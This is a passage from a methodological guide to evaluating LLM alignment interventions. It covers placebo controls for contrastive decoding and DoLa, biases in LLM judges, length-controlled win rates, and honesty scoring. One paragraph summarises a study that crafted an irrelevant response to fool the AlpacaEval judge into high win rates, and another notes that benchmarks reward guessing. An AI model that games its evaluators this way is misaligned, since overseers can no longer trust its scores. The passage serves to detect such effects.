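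Later papers still use a sampled baseline. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025), sampling scored 83.21% on COCO images, VCD 82.33% and the new method 85.77%. *SDCD* (2026) reports 82.93% for ordinary decoding on random COCO questions and 85.90% for its own method, but Yin and colleagues got 87.1% from greedy decoding on the same kind of questions. The setups may differ, so this doesn't prove that greedy decoding would have beaten SDCD, but it would have been an easy baseline to include.

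### Replacing the correction with a constant or with noise

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, asked whether the correction depends on what is in the image. They gave 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images to LLaVA-1.5-7B and examined its "Yes" answers. In the VCD test, 257 of these answers were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct.

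A useful correction should push hallucinated answers towards "No" more than correct ones. The researchers measured the chance that it does so for a randomly chosen pair of one hallucinated and one correct answer (the AUC). An AUC of 0.5 means the correction is unrelated to hallucination. VCD scored 0.523 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.55), and it pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "Yes".

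A result near 0.5 could also mean that the test is too insensitive to detect a real effect. To check this, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial correction from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the object is present. This correction scored an AUC of 0.885 on the same test. Such a check, called a positive control, makes a null result much more convincing.

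They then replaced VCD's correction with a constant, adding the same number to the score for "Yes" on every question. The best constant reached 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.04% for VCD. They chose it on the same 9,000 questions they used to score it, but tuning one number on that many questions can overfit only slightly. A constant equal to VCD's average shift, which needed no search, reached 86.48%. Using the average removes the correction's variation between questions, which is the only part that could carry information about the image, and accuracy was 1.4 points higher than with VCD.

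Bendre and colleagues extend this conclusion to ICD and SID, where their evidence is weaker. The AUC was 0.639 for ICD and 0.691 for SID, both clearly above chance. SID raised the relative score of "Yes" by 3.11 on average when the object was present and by 1.61 when it was absent. Both shifts are in the wrong direction for reducing hallucination, but the difference between them carries information about whether the object is present. Subtracting a constant from SID's correction might therefore make it useful. A fair test would compare SID plus a tuned constant with a tuned constant alone.

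For captions, they measured how many of 500 descriptions mentioned at least one absent object. Lower percentages are better.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

On LLaVA, they also replaced each correction with random numbers of the same average and spread, keeping the constraint. Replacing VCD's correction with noise gave 51.4%, against 57.2% for VCD, and replacing SID's gave 51.5%, against 51.8%. Random numbers contain no information about the picture, so VCD's subtraction can't explain the reduction in hallucination here. The noise's two-point advantage over the constraint alone is probably chance, since a percentage from 500 captions has a standard error of about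 2.2 points.

### The case for contrastive decoding

Wang and colleagues' August 2026 survey of decoding methods still describes contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) reports that VCD substantially improved a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and takes this as confirmation that visual contrast works. But an improvement over ordinary decoding can't confirm that visual contrast was responsible, because a constant or the plausibility constraint might also have produced it.

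Chen and colleagues offer better evidence for some of the methods. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 images, each with five options, only one of which was in the picture. A general preference for "Yes" can't help on such questions. They also measured the correction before applying any constraint. Their tests included AvisC, which produces the worse run by keeping only the parts of the image that receive unusually high attention.

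| Method | Correction favours the true object | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | – | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| SID | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD fails this test as well, but the other three methods look much better. However, these accuracies come from sampling at temperature 1, so the gains could come from effectively lowering the temperature. Suppose the worse run gave every option the same score. The formula would then multiply the differences between the original scores by 1 + α, which is the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/(1 + α). The correction would favour the true object whenever the model already did, and sampled accuracy would rise without any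 new information. Ordinary sampling at temperature 0.5 for α = 1, or 0.25 for α = 3, would control for this effect.

The POPE results suggest that the comparison with greedy decoding matters. With sampling, AvisC raised the share of present objects that the model recognised from 74.4% to 76.0%, and lowered the share of absent objects that it wrongly reported as present from 8.1% to 7.0%. Chen and colleagues describe this as genuine suppression of hallucination. Counts from Bendre and colleagues imply that greedy decoding scored 76.7% and 5.7%, both better than AvisC's results. The two teams used the same model and type of questions, though details of their setups may differ. The evidence against VCD is strong, but AvisC and SID still need to be compared with greedy decoding on the five-option test.

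### DoLa and answer length

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to text-only models in *DoLa*. They used an early layer of the network as the worse run, reasoning that factual knowledge emerges mainly in later layers. At each step, DoLa picks the early layer whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's. It scores each token as log(q/q*), where q is the final layer's probability and q* is the early layer's, and applies the plausibility constraint with a threshold of 0.1.

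On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's score on the multiple-choice measure MC2 from 40.6% to 63.8%. MC2 is the share of the total probability that goes to true answers instead of false ones.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found that much of this gain came from the scoring. The usual way to score an answer of several tokens is to add up the tokens' log probabilities, which are never above zero, so extra tokens can't raise the total. Chuang and colleagues instead added up DoLa's raw scores without first converting them to probabilities. These scores were positive, so longer answers received higher totals.

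For the placebo, Da Silva and colleagues used only the final layer's scores. They made them all positive, added 20 to each and summed them over the answer. The added constant alone gives a ten-token answer 100 points more than a five-token one. MC2 rose from 0.406 to 0.615, almost the same as the 0.618 DoLa reached with the flawed scoring. With correct scoring, DoLa reached 0.520.

The remaining gain of 11 points is substantial, and DoLa also raised the same model's accuracy from 58% to 63% on FACTOR, a test of choosing the factual continuation of a text. But DoLa rarely helped other models. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models from seven families, trying several layer ranges and constraint thresholds for each. Apart from the original LLaMA, only Pythia improved clearly on TruthfulQA, and its FACTOR accuracy fell from 51% to 48%. Llama 3 8B's scores didn't change on either test, and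 Qwen 2 72B's MC2 fell from 0.63 to 0.46. True and false answers generally began to gain probability at the same layer, so an early layer did little to distinguish them.

### A placebo for each family of methods

The same approach works for other interventions, as the table shows.

| Intervention | What the placebo changes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | A random vector of equal length replaces the learned one | Layer, strength and prompt |
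| Reward-guided decoding | The rewards are shuffled among the candidates | Candidates, reward values and their weight |
| Best-of-N | A random choice replaces the highest-rated response | N, temperature and prompt |
| Contrastive decoding | A constant or matched noise replaces the correction | Plausibility constraint and temperature |
| Self-revision | A critique of some other answer replaces the real one | Number of rounds and length of the critique |

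A random vector is a weak control for steering. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about 1/√4096 = 1/64, so it hardly affects any particular feature. Vectors made from the real examples with shuffled labels, like Raj's, are a harder test because they reflect how the model's activations normally vary. Shuffling tends to produce a short vector, so the researcher should rescale it to match the real one's length.

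One random vector isn't enough, because it may help or harm by chance. If the researcher draws 19, an uninformative learned vector has a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all, provided all 20 vectors are tuned the same way.

For guided decoding, the researcher should shuffle the rewards separately at each step. Adding the same random number to every candidate's score would not work as a placebo because it leaves their probabilities unchanged.

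In Best-of-N, replacing the reward model's choice with a random one gives the same expected score as a single sample, so the researcher can estimate this baseline by averaging the scores of all N responses. A more demanding test picks the longest response instead. If that response wins as often as the reward model's choice, the reward model may be contributing little beyond a preference for length.

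### What follows when the placebo works

When a placebo does as well as the real method, the explanation for the method fails, but the method as a whole may still be useful. Someone who has to sample because they need varied captions would get fewer invented objects by adding the plausibility constraint. They could leave out the subtraction and avoid the second run of the model. *Staying VIGILant* measured the delay per token with VCD at 1.78 times the usual.

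A successful placebo may still be a poor method. The constant that favours "Yes" helped on COCO questions because the model said "Yes" too rarely. On the adversarial GQA questions, where the model said "Yes" too often, the same constant would probably lower accuracy.

A placebo has matched the method only if the interval for the difference between them is narrow. If the interval runs from −3 to 5 points, the ingredient could still add five points, but if it runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the ingredient adds almost nothing on that test.

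If the method clearly beats its placebo, the ingredient matters, but not necessarily for the reason its designers gave. A steering vector for honesty might beat every random vector because it makes answers longer and the judge prefers long answers. To rule this out, the researcher would need a placebo that lengthens answers by the same amount.

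## Judge bias in helpfulness scores

Helpfulness has no answer key, so most helpfulness scores come from a judge model. The judge can favour answers that are presented first, that are long, heavily formatted or polite, or that resemble its own text. An intervention that changes any of these features can raise its win rate without making answers more useful.

### How a judge scores an answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the two formats that most papers still use. In pairwise judging, the judge reads the user's question and two answers, writes a short comparison and gives a verdict of A, B or tie. In single-answer grading, the judge reads one answer and rates it from 1 to 10.

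Pairwise judging detects smaller differences than rating does, since two answers that would both get an 8 may still look different side by side. But it needs more calls when there are many systems. Comparing every pair of ten systems takes 45 calls per question, while rating each system takes ten. Ratings are less stable, because a new version of the judge may use the scale differently.

Some alignment papers combine the two formats. The judge reads both answers in one prompt and rates each, and the higher rating wins. This is still a comparison, so the order of the answers can affect it. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark of 805 prompts, records the judge's probability of preferring each answer, so an answer with a 70% probability counts as 0.7 of a win.

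The standard pairwise prompt from 2023 asks the judge to consider "depth" and "level of detail", then tells it not to let length influence the evaluation. These instructions conflict because adding detail makes a response longer.

### Order of presentation

To measure the effect of order, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that neither answer should be better on average. GPT-4, as judge, gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. It favoured the answer shown first in 30% of cases and the one shown second in 5%. As judges, GPT-3.5 favoured the answer shown first in 50% of cases and Claude-v1 in 75%.

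If a team used that GPT-4 judge to test an intervention that did nothing, and always put its own answers first, it would report a win rate of 62.5%. The consistent verdicts would split evenly, giving the team wins in 32.5% of comparisons, and the first-position verdicts would add another 30%. The judge's prompt already included an instruction to ignore the order, so that instruction alone does not remove the bias.

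*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) ran similar tests on five newer judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Each bias score is the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share for the other, so it runs from −1 to 1. If ties count as half a win, a score of b corresponds to a win rate of (1 + b)/2. When the two answers were identical, position bias was at most 0.04, or a win rate of 52%.

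Identical answers are an easy test, however, and even the 2023 judges called them a tie. Soumik also showed the judges, in both orders, 400 real pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human verdicts. If a judge's two verdicts disagreed, the result counted as a tie. This raised the tie rate by 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the judge, so roughly that share of verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. Some of the changes may be random variation in the judge's output. Changes that go equally in both directions add noise to a win rate but don't bias it.

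Swapping the order of the two answers is the usual remedy for position bias, but its measured effect varies. It raised agreement with human verdicts by 0.7 to 4.7 points on MT-Bench and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal.

The scoring rule probably explains much of this contrast. Human raters called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, while four of the five judges did so only 3% to 4% of the time, so the extra ties from swapping often matched the human verdict. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so every tie counts as an error. If a judge gave contradictory verdicts on 20 of 200 LLMBar pairs, it would get about ten of them right by luck in a single order, but none after swapping. A win rate gives half credit for a tie, so it avoids this loss. Researchers comparing two systems should therefore judge both orders,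 or randomise the order if twice as many calls would be too expensive.

### Length

Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, which made the answers longer but added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it in two cases (9%).

Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer expanded on the other without adding facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. Another 50 pairs presented the same content with and without markdown, the notation that chat applications turn into headings, bullet points and bold text. The table converts the bias scores to win rates, where 50% means no preference.

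| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 55% |

With 50 pairs, the length figures have standard errors of up to 7 points. The results for Claude and GPT-4o are therefore consistent with no preference, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama clearly favoured padding.

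Soumik ran a second test to see whether the judges could recognise useful length. He cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. So a preference for the longer answer can reflect real quality in one pair and padding in another, which makes length hard to correct for.

### Formatting

Soumik's headline range for style bias, 0.10 to 0.76, comes from the markdown pairs. Each score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, averaged over both orders of the answers. The scores don't cover tone, vocabulary or other aspects of style. They also don't mean that formatting decides 10% to 76% of verdicts on a real benchmark, where the answers also differ in content.

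Even so, an intervention can gain a lot from formatting. Suppose it turns a fifth of a model's answers from prose into markdown and changes nothing else. With a judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would win 88% of comparisons on the reformatted answers and 50% on the rest, so its overall win rate would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 88%, or 57.6%. A system prompt that asks for careful, organised answers could easily have this effect, and so could a reward model that gives lists higher scores.

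Judges may sometimes be right to prefer markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude preferred it in every mathematics comparison, where numbered steps can help the reader. In creative writing, Claude showed no preference and GPT-4o favoured prose. To compare the judges with people, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in 30 pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o picked it 73% to 97% of the time. That gap is too large to dismiss, although two annotators can't establish what users in general prefer.

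Soumik collected these results between April and June 2025, and newer models have since replaced the judges. Soumik released the pairs, so a team using a current judge can run the same pairs through it.

### Tone

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. They changed the prompt so that the judge gave an overall preference and separate preferences for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They compared the resulting scores across a range of models, most of them fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B.

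Style had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, averaged over four judges. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, because each judge gave all six scores together and a good overall impression could have raised its style rating.

Their second experiment is better evidence because it changed one feature at a time. They made four altered versions of the highest-scoring model's answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote three of them, with instructions to leave the facts alone: one bland and repetitive, one as compressed as possible, and one in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone. For the fourth, they reversed one important fact in each answer by hand. The last column of the table shows what would happen to a model that started at 50%.

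| Change | Relative loss of score | A score of 50% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Bland wording | 8% | 46% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% | 43.5% |
| Compressed | 63% | 18.5% |
| Sarcastic | 96% | 2% |

Sarcasm lowered the helpfulness score over seven times as much as a serious factual error did. The changes weren't equally strong, since sarcasm affected the whole answer and the error affected one claim. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have failed to detect some errors, rather than detecting them and giving them little weight. Compression may have removed useful explanation even if the facts remained. Even so, an intervention that makes a model more courteous and slightly less accurate could raise its score on this benchmark.

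A suitable control is to prompt the baseline to match the tone of the aligned model's answers. If a steering vector for helpfulness makes answers warmer, the researcher can add "answer warmly" to the baseline's prompt and see how much of the gain remains. Tone also includes how confident an answer sounds, which matters most when the score is meant to measure honesty.

### Preference for the judge's own text

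Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did. For Claude-v1 the difference was 25%, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own answers. The researchers considered the data too limited to establish a self-preference, partly because it's difficult to rewrite one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality.

Dubois and colleagues had three judges compare several models with GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus scored 40.4% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and 43.3% when Claude judged itself. Claude's self-preference is larger than this small increase suggests, because it gave the other three models 2.6 to 9.7 points less than GPT-4 Turbo did. Mistral Large gave itself 12.8 points more than GPT-4 Turbo did, but it also gave the others 4.1 to 9.6 points more. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and both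 Claude and Mistral still preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to their own.

In Soumik's tests, preferences between model families varied and didn't consistently favour the judge's own family. The models wrote those answers independently, so a preference could also reflect a difference in quality.

Self-preference is a smaller concern for most inference-time comparisons, because the same model writes both answers. It matters more when the intervention brings in another model's text, for example if GPT-4 writes the worked examples in a prompt and then judges the result. The simplest check is to repeat the comparison with a judge from a different model family.

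### What the judge's prompt rewards

Feuer and colleagues found that the judge's instructions and the choice of baseline affected Arena-Hard-Auto scores more than the other design choices they varied. The instructions define what "better" means in the results, but alignment papers often put them in an appendix.

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) introduced AISP, which adds random noise to a model's final activations and gradually shifts the noise towards values that produced high-reward responses. The paper compared AISP with a strong baseline, Best-of-N with the same number of samples (1,024). GPT-4 gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10 for its harmlessness, helpfulness and "level of detail".

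A single score hides which of these qualities changed. Extra detail can make up for slightly more harm, and a safe refusal can lose to a risky answer because it contains less information. The prompt's longer list of factors includes depth and level of detail, both of which favour long answers. Another instruction in the prompt is not to penalise answers cut off by a length limit. This is fair to a model limited to 128 tokens, but it removes an advantage that a short, complete answer should have.

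The published prompt places AISP's answer before the baseline's, and the paper doesn't mention swapping the order. Over 12 combinations of model, reward model and dataset, AISP's win rate against Best-of-N averaged 52.5%, counting ties as half a win. Order alone would produce this lead if the judge favoured the first position 5 percentage points more often than the second. In the 2023 test of GPT-4, the difference was 25 points. The answers in that test were unusually similar, so the bias here may have been smaller, but running the comparison in both orders would have shown whether order explained the lead.

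*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaSearch, a method that builds an answer in blocks and tries more candidates for the early blocks than for the later ones. Its evaluation handled answer order better, shuffling the two answers and repeating each evaluation three times, but its prompts have other problems.

One prompt is labelled "Helpfulness and Harmlessness", but it tells the judge to compare the answers solely on harmlessness. Under that rule, a polite refusal to help with a tax form is as good as a correct explanation, and better than an explanation with a rude remark in it. The resulting win rates can't show whether the answers became more useful. Judging helpfulness while ignoring harm would reward a model for giving clear directions to someone planning a crime. Scoring the two qualities separately would show when one improves while the other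 gets worse.

Quamar and colleagues also forbade ties. This forces a choice even when the answers are equally harmless, and the judge may decide by length or formatting. Suppose 200 of 300 prompts produce two equally harmless answers, and the method wins 60 of the other 100. If ties are allowed and count as half a win, the method's win rate is (60 + 100)/300, or 53%. If the judge must choose and picks the method's better-formatted answer in 140 of the 200 equal pairs, the win rate rises to 67%. Forcing a choice avoids this bias only if the judge chooses between equal answers at random.

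Under their prompt for school mathematics problems, the judge should prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. If both are correct, it should strongly prefer the longer, more detailed answer, ideally with numbered steps. If the original model already solves 80% of the problems, correctness can decide at most 20% of comparisons in the method's favour, and presentation decides most of the rest. The method could therefore have a high win rate without being better at mathematics.

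The reward model may have strengthened this effect. It scores the reasoning at the end of each step, and the software identifies steps by markers such as "1." or "Step 1". The search could therefore favour numbered answers for the same reason as the judge. Best-of-N used the same reward model, so it may have benefited too, though not necessarily as much.

These problems also have numerical answers, which a program can check. The judge received no answer key, although Zheng and colleagues had shown that one can reduce errors. On ten mathematics questions, with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in three with one.

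### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues tried to remove the effect of length from AlpacaEval with a regression. It predicts the probability that model m beats baseline b on prompt x:

P(m wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ·tanh(Δ/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x]

The sum in brackets is in log-odds, meaning ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, and the logistic function converts it back to a probability. Each term has a separate job:

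- θ_m − θ_b is the general difference between the two models.
- φ·tanh(Δ/σ) is the effect of length. Δ is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, σ is the standard deviation of this difference across prompts, and φ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on it. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less: it equals 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two.
- (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x allows for prompts of different difficulty. γ_x is the difficulty of prompt x for the baseline, and the ψ values describe how much each model's results depend on it.

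The length-controlled win rate is the average, over all prompts, of the win probabilities that the fitted regression predicts when its length term is set to zero. It still works as a win rate, with 50% meaning no difference between the models. Dividing the raw win rate by answer length would lose this property.

In an invented example, an intervention has a raw win rate of 58%, which is a log-odds of ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. Its answers are typically one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.37, so the length term is 0.37 × 0.76, or 0.28. Subtracting it leaves 0.04, which converts back to a win rate of 51%. This example treats every prompt alike, whereas the real calculation averages over prompts.

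The adjusted win rate of 51% is only as reliable as the estimate of φ, the length effect. The win rate would be 54% if the true effect were 0.15, and 48% if the effect were 0.41. The researcher should refit the regression in every bootstrap draw so that the interval includes this uncertainty.

The adjustment reduces the benefit of asking for longer answers. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its raw win rate to 64.3% but its adjusted win rate only to 51.6%. Asking for concise answers lowered the raw rate to 22.9% and the adjusted rate to 41.9%. For Claude 2.1, however, asking for detail still raised the adjusted rate from 25.3% to 30.3%. The regression may have missed part of the length bias, or the detailed answers may really have been better.

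They also checked the scores against Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also favour long answers.

The regression is less trustworthy when the lengths differ greatly. Kanai and colleagues limited AISP to 128 tokens on AlpacaEval, while GPT-4 Turbo's answers average about 2,000 characters, several times as long. AISP's raw win rate was 2.86% and Best-of-N's was 2.24%, each with a standard error of more than half a point. The adjustment raised these rates to 5.64% and 3.95% by predicting how the judge would rate much longer answers that neither method wrote. The larger adjusted gap is therefore weak evidence that AISP is better.

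Someone who knows about the correction can also exploit it. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's worse answers to a few characters, so the regression attributed the losses to length and the score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large values of φ reduced the manipulated score only to 12.2%.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) describe a much more extreme attack in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. They submitted the same irrelevant response to all 805 AlpacaEval prompts and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. They wrote the response to exploit the judge and refined it using the judge's feedback on other prompts. Irrelevant responses that used only self-praise won less than 1% of the time.

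The crafted response had a raw win rate of 76.9%, and the length adjustment made the failure worse by raising the score because the response was short. A high length-controlled win rate therefore isn't proof of useful answers, though this result doesn't mean that the judge usually prefers nonsense. An intervention that never optimises against the judge is unlikely to produce such text. Here, reading a handful of the responses would have been enough to see the problem.

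### When extra length is real help

Suppose someone asks how to renew a passport. The baseline lists the form and the fee, while the intervention also explains that the old photo won't be accepted and that the process takes six weeks. These useful details make the second answer longer. If the intervention tends to win on prompts where it adds this kind of information, length correlates with winning, and the regression attributes part of the gain to length. Setting the length term to zero then removes some of the real improvement.

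Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes users want a comparison at equal length. This assumption suits a leaderboard that developers might try to game. It is less suitable for an intervention meant to make answers more thorough, because the extra length is how the intervention helps.

A more direct test is to have the baseline write answers as long as the intervention's. The researcher adds a target length to the baseline's prompt and adjusts that target on practice questions. For each test question, the baseline can write several answers, and the researcher keeps the one closest in length to the intervention's answer before any judge sees them. Matching only the average length isn't enough, because the intervention may produce long answers to some questions and short answers to others.

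The table shows three possible results for an intervention with a raw win rate of 58%.

| Length-controlled win rate | Win rate against equally long answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | The gain comes with length, and a request for longer answers would do as well |
| 51% | 57% | The intervention uses the extra words better, and the adjustment hid a real gain |
| 57% | 51% | The regression missed much of the effect of length, or asking for longer answers also improved their content |

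With a matched baseline, the judge compares real answers that a user could have received, whereas the regression predicts verdicts on answers that nobody wrote. But a model may meet a word target by adding filler, which makes the baseline too easy to beat. The prompt should therefore ask for useful detail, and the researcher should check some of the results. The researcher can also run a second comparison, in which the model with the intervention is asked for answers as short as the baseline's normal ones. If the intervention wins at both lengths, length is unlikely to explain its advantage.

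### Style control and other remedies

The same kind of regression can adjust for formatting. Chatbot Arena's style control adds differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages to the Bradley–Terry model behind its rankings. Each model's score then estimates how often it would win if its answers had the same length and formatting as its opponents'. The verdicts come from people, so the adjustment removes some real user preferences. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and extra length can make them more complete. Style control also adjusts only for the features it counts, so it doesn't correct for a sarcastic or flattering tone.

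Researchers can also use a program to strip headings, bullets and bold text from both answers before judging, but it should leave code and tables alone because their layout carries meaning. Soumik recommends removing formatting but did not test it in the study. Judging both the original and stripped versions shows how much of the gain depends on formatting. Stripping doesn't undo changes in wording or organisation that came with the lists.

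Changing the judge's instructions has had mixed results. When Soumik made the judges reason step by step before giving a verdict, markdown bias fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. But GPT-4o's preference for longer answers rose from a nearly neutral −0.04 to 0.26.

A more elaborate strategy combined step-by-step reasoning, a scoring guide with five criteria, and judgments in both response orders. It raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed. Claude's markdown bias rose slightly, to 0.73. A team that adopts such a strategy should therefore measure each bias again, even if the judge agrees with people more often.

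## Scoring honesty without rewarding caution or confidence

An honesty score can rise because a model gets more answers right, because it answers fewer questions, or because it stops saying things it believes to be false. A developer may want all three, but can't tell from a single score which one changed.

### Four meanings of honesty

| Quality | What it means | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
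| Accuracy | The model's answers are right | Count the right answers |
| Calibration | The model's confidence matches how often it is right | Compare stated probabilities with results |
| Abstention | The model declines questions it would get wrong | Count right, wrong and declined answers separately |
| Sincerity | The model says what it believes | Ask about the same fact neutrally and under pressure to lie |

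A model is sincere but inaccurate when it repeats a false date it has learned. It may have learned all the facts and still be lying when it praises a faulty product on a developer's orders.

To measure calibration, researchers need a probability for each answer. They can ask the model to state one, calculate it from the token probabilities, or count how often repeated samples agree. A common summary is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

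Suppose models A and B each get 60 of 100 questions right. Model A gives every answer a 60% probability of being right. Model B gives 50 answers a probability of 90%, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a probability of 30%, and 15 of them are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but A's Brier score is 0.24 and B's is 0.15 (lower is better), because B's confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. If each model had to decline half the questions, B could keep its confident answers and get 45 out of 50 right. A could only choose at random and would get about 30 out of 50 right.

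### The cost of a wrong answer

In another invented example, a baseline answers all 100 factual questions and an intervention declines 35 of them. The last row of the table shows the average result if the baseline declined 35 questions at random.

| Condition | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
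| Intervention | 50 | 15 | 35 | 30% | 35 |
| Baseline, declining at random | 39 | 26 | 35 | 43% | 13 |

The intervention lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. Among the questions not answered correctly, it also lowers the share answered wrongly from 100% to 30%. One team could report these results as a loss of knowledge, and another could report them as a large fall in hallucination.

To combine the counts, the team has to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, the baseline scores 60 − 40c and the intervention scores 50 − 15c. The two tie at c = 0.4. The baseline is better for a pub quiz, where a wrong guess loses no points, but the intervention is better for a medical reference tool, where one wrong dose could outweigh several right answers.

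The penalty c for a wrong answer determines when a model should answer. A guess with probability p of being right scores p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 29% for c = 0.4, 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3. When c = 0, the threshold is zero, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score.

Most benchmarks set c to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations persist partly because developers optimise models for tests that reward guessing. They want researchers to change how the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards are scored, since adding more hallucination tests would leave that incentive in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench among the widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.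 The argument is strongest for factual questions and weaker for SWE-bench, where the task is to repair software and admitting uncertainty doesn't accomplish it.

The incentive also affects interventions without training. A team that tunes a steering vector on accuracy alone will tend to choose a strength at which the model guesses.

Penalising errors can instead reward caution. Declining at random lowers the rate in the fifth column from 100% to 43% without identifying which answers are wrong. A fall in that rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect the limits of its knowledge.

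### Errors at the same number of answers

A fairer way to compare methods is to count the errors each makes when answering the same number of questions. The researcher runs each method at several levels of caution and plots wrong answers against coverage, the share of questions the model answers. A lower curve is better because it means fewer errors at the same coverage.

The plain-prompting control is an instruction to the model to answer only if it is sure. Testing several versions of this instruction gives several points on the curve, as in these invented results.

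| Condition | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Told to decline if it has no idea | 88 | 58 | 30 |
| Told to answer only if sure | 70 | 53 | 17 |
| Told to answer only if at least 90% sure | 52 | 43 | 9 |
| Intervention | 65 | 50 | 15 |

No prompt gives exactly 65 answers, but a developer could average that many by using the "only if sure" prompt on 13 of every 18 questions, chosen at random, and the "90% sure" prompt on the rest. This mixture would make about 14.8 errors, almost the same as the intervention's 15. The intervention has made the model more cautious, but no better than prompting does at choosing which questions to decline. Eight errors at the same coverage would be much stronger evidence of an improvement.

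A real test needs more than 100 questions, because at that size a count of 15 has a standard error of about 3.6. The researcher should also vary the intervention's strength to draw a curve for it. If the two curves cross, the better method depends on how many questions the user needs answered.

To check whether the intervention changed the model's accuracy as well as its caution, the researcher can run both versions again and tell them to answer every question. If both get about 60 right, the intervention mainly affected whether the model answered. If the version with the intervention gets 68 right and the other still gets about 60, the intervention also improved the answers.

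### How much current models guess

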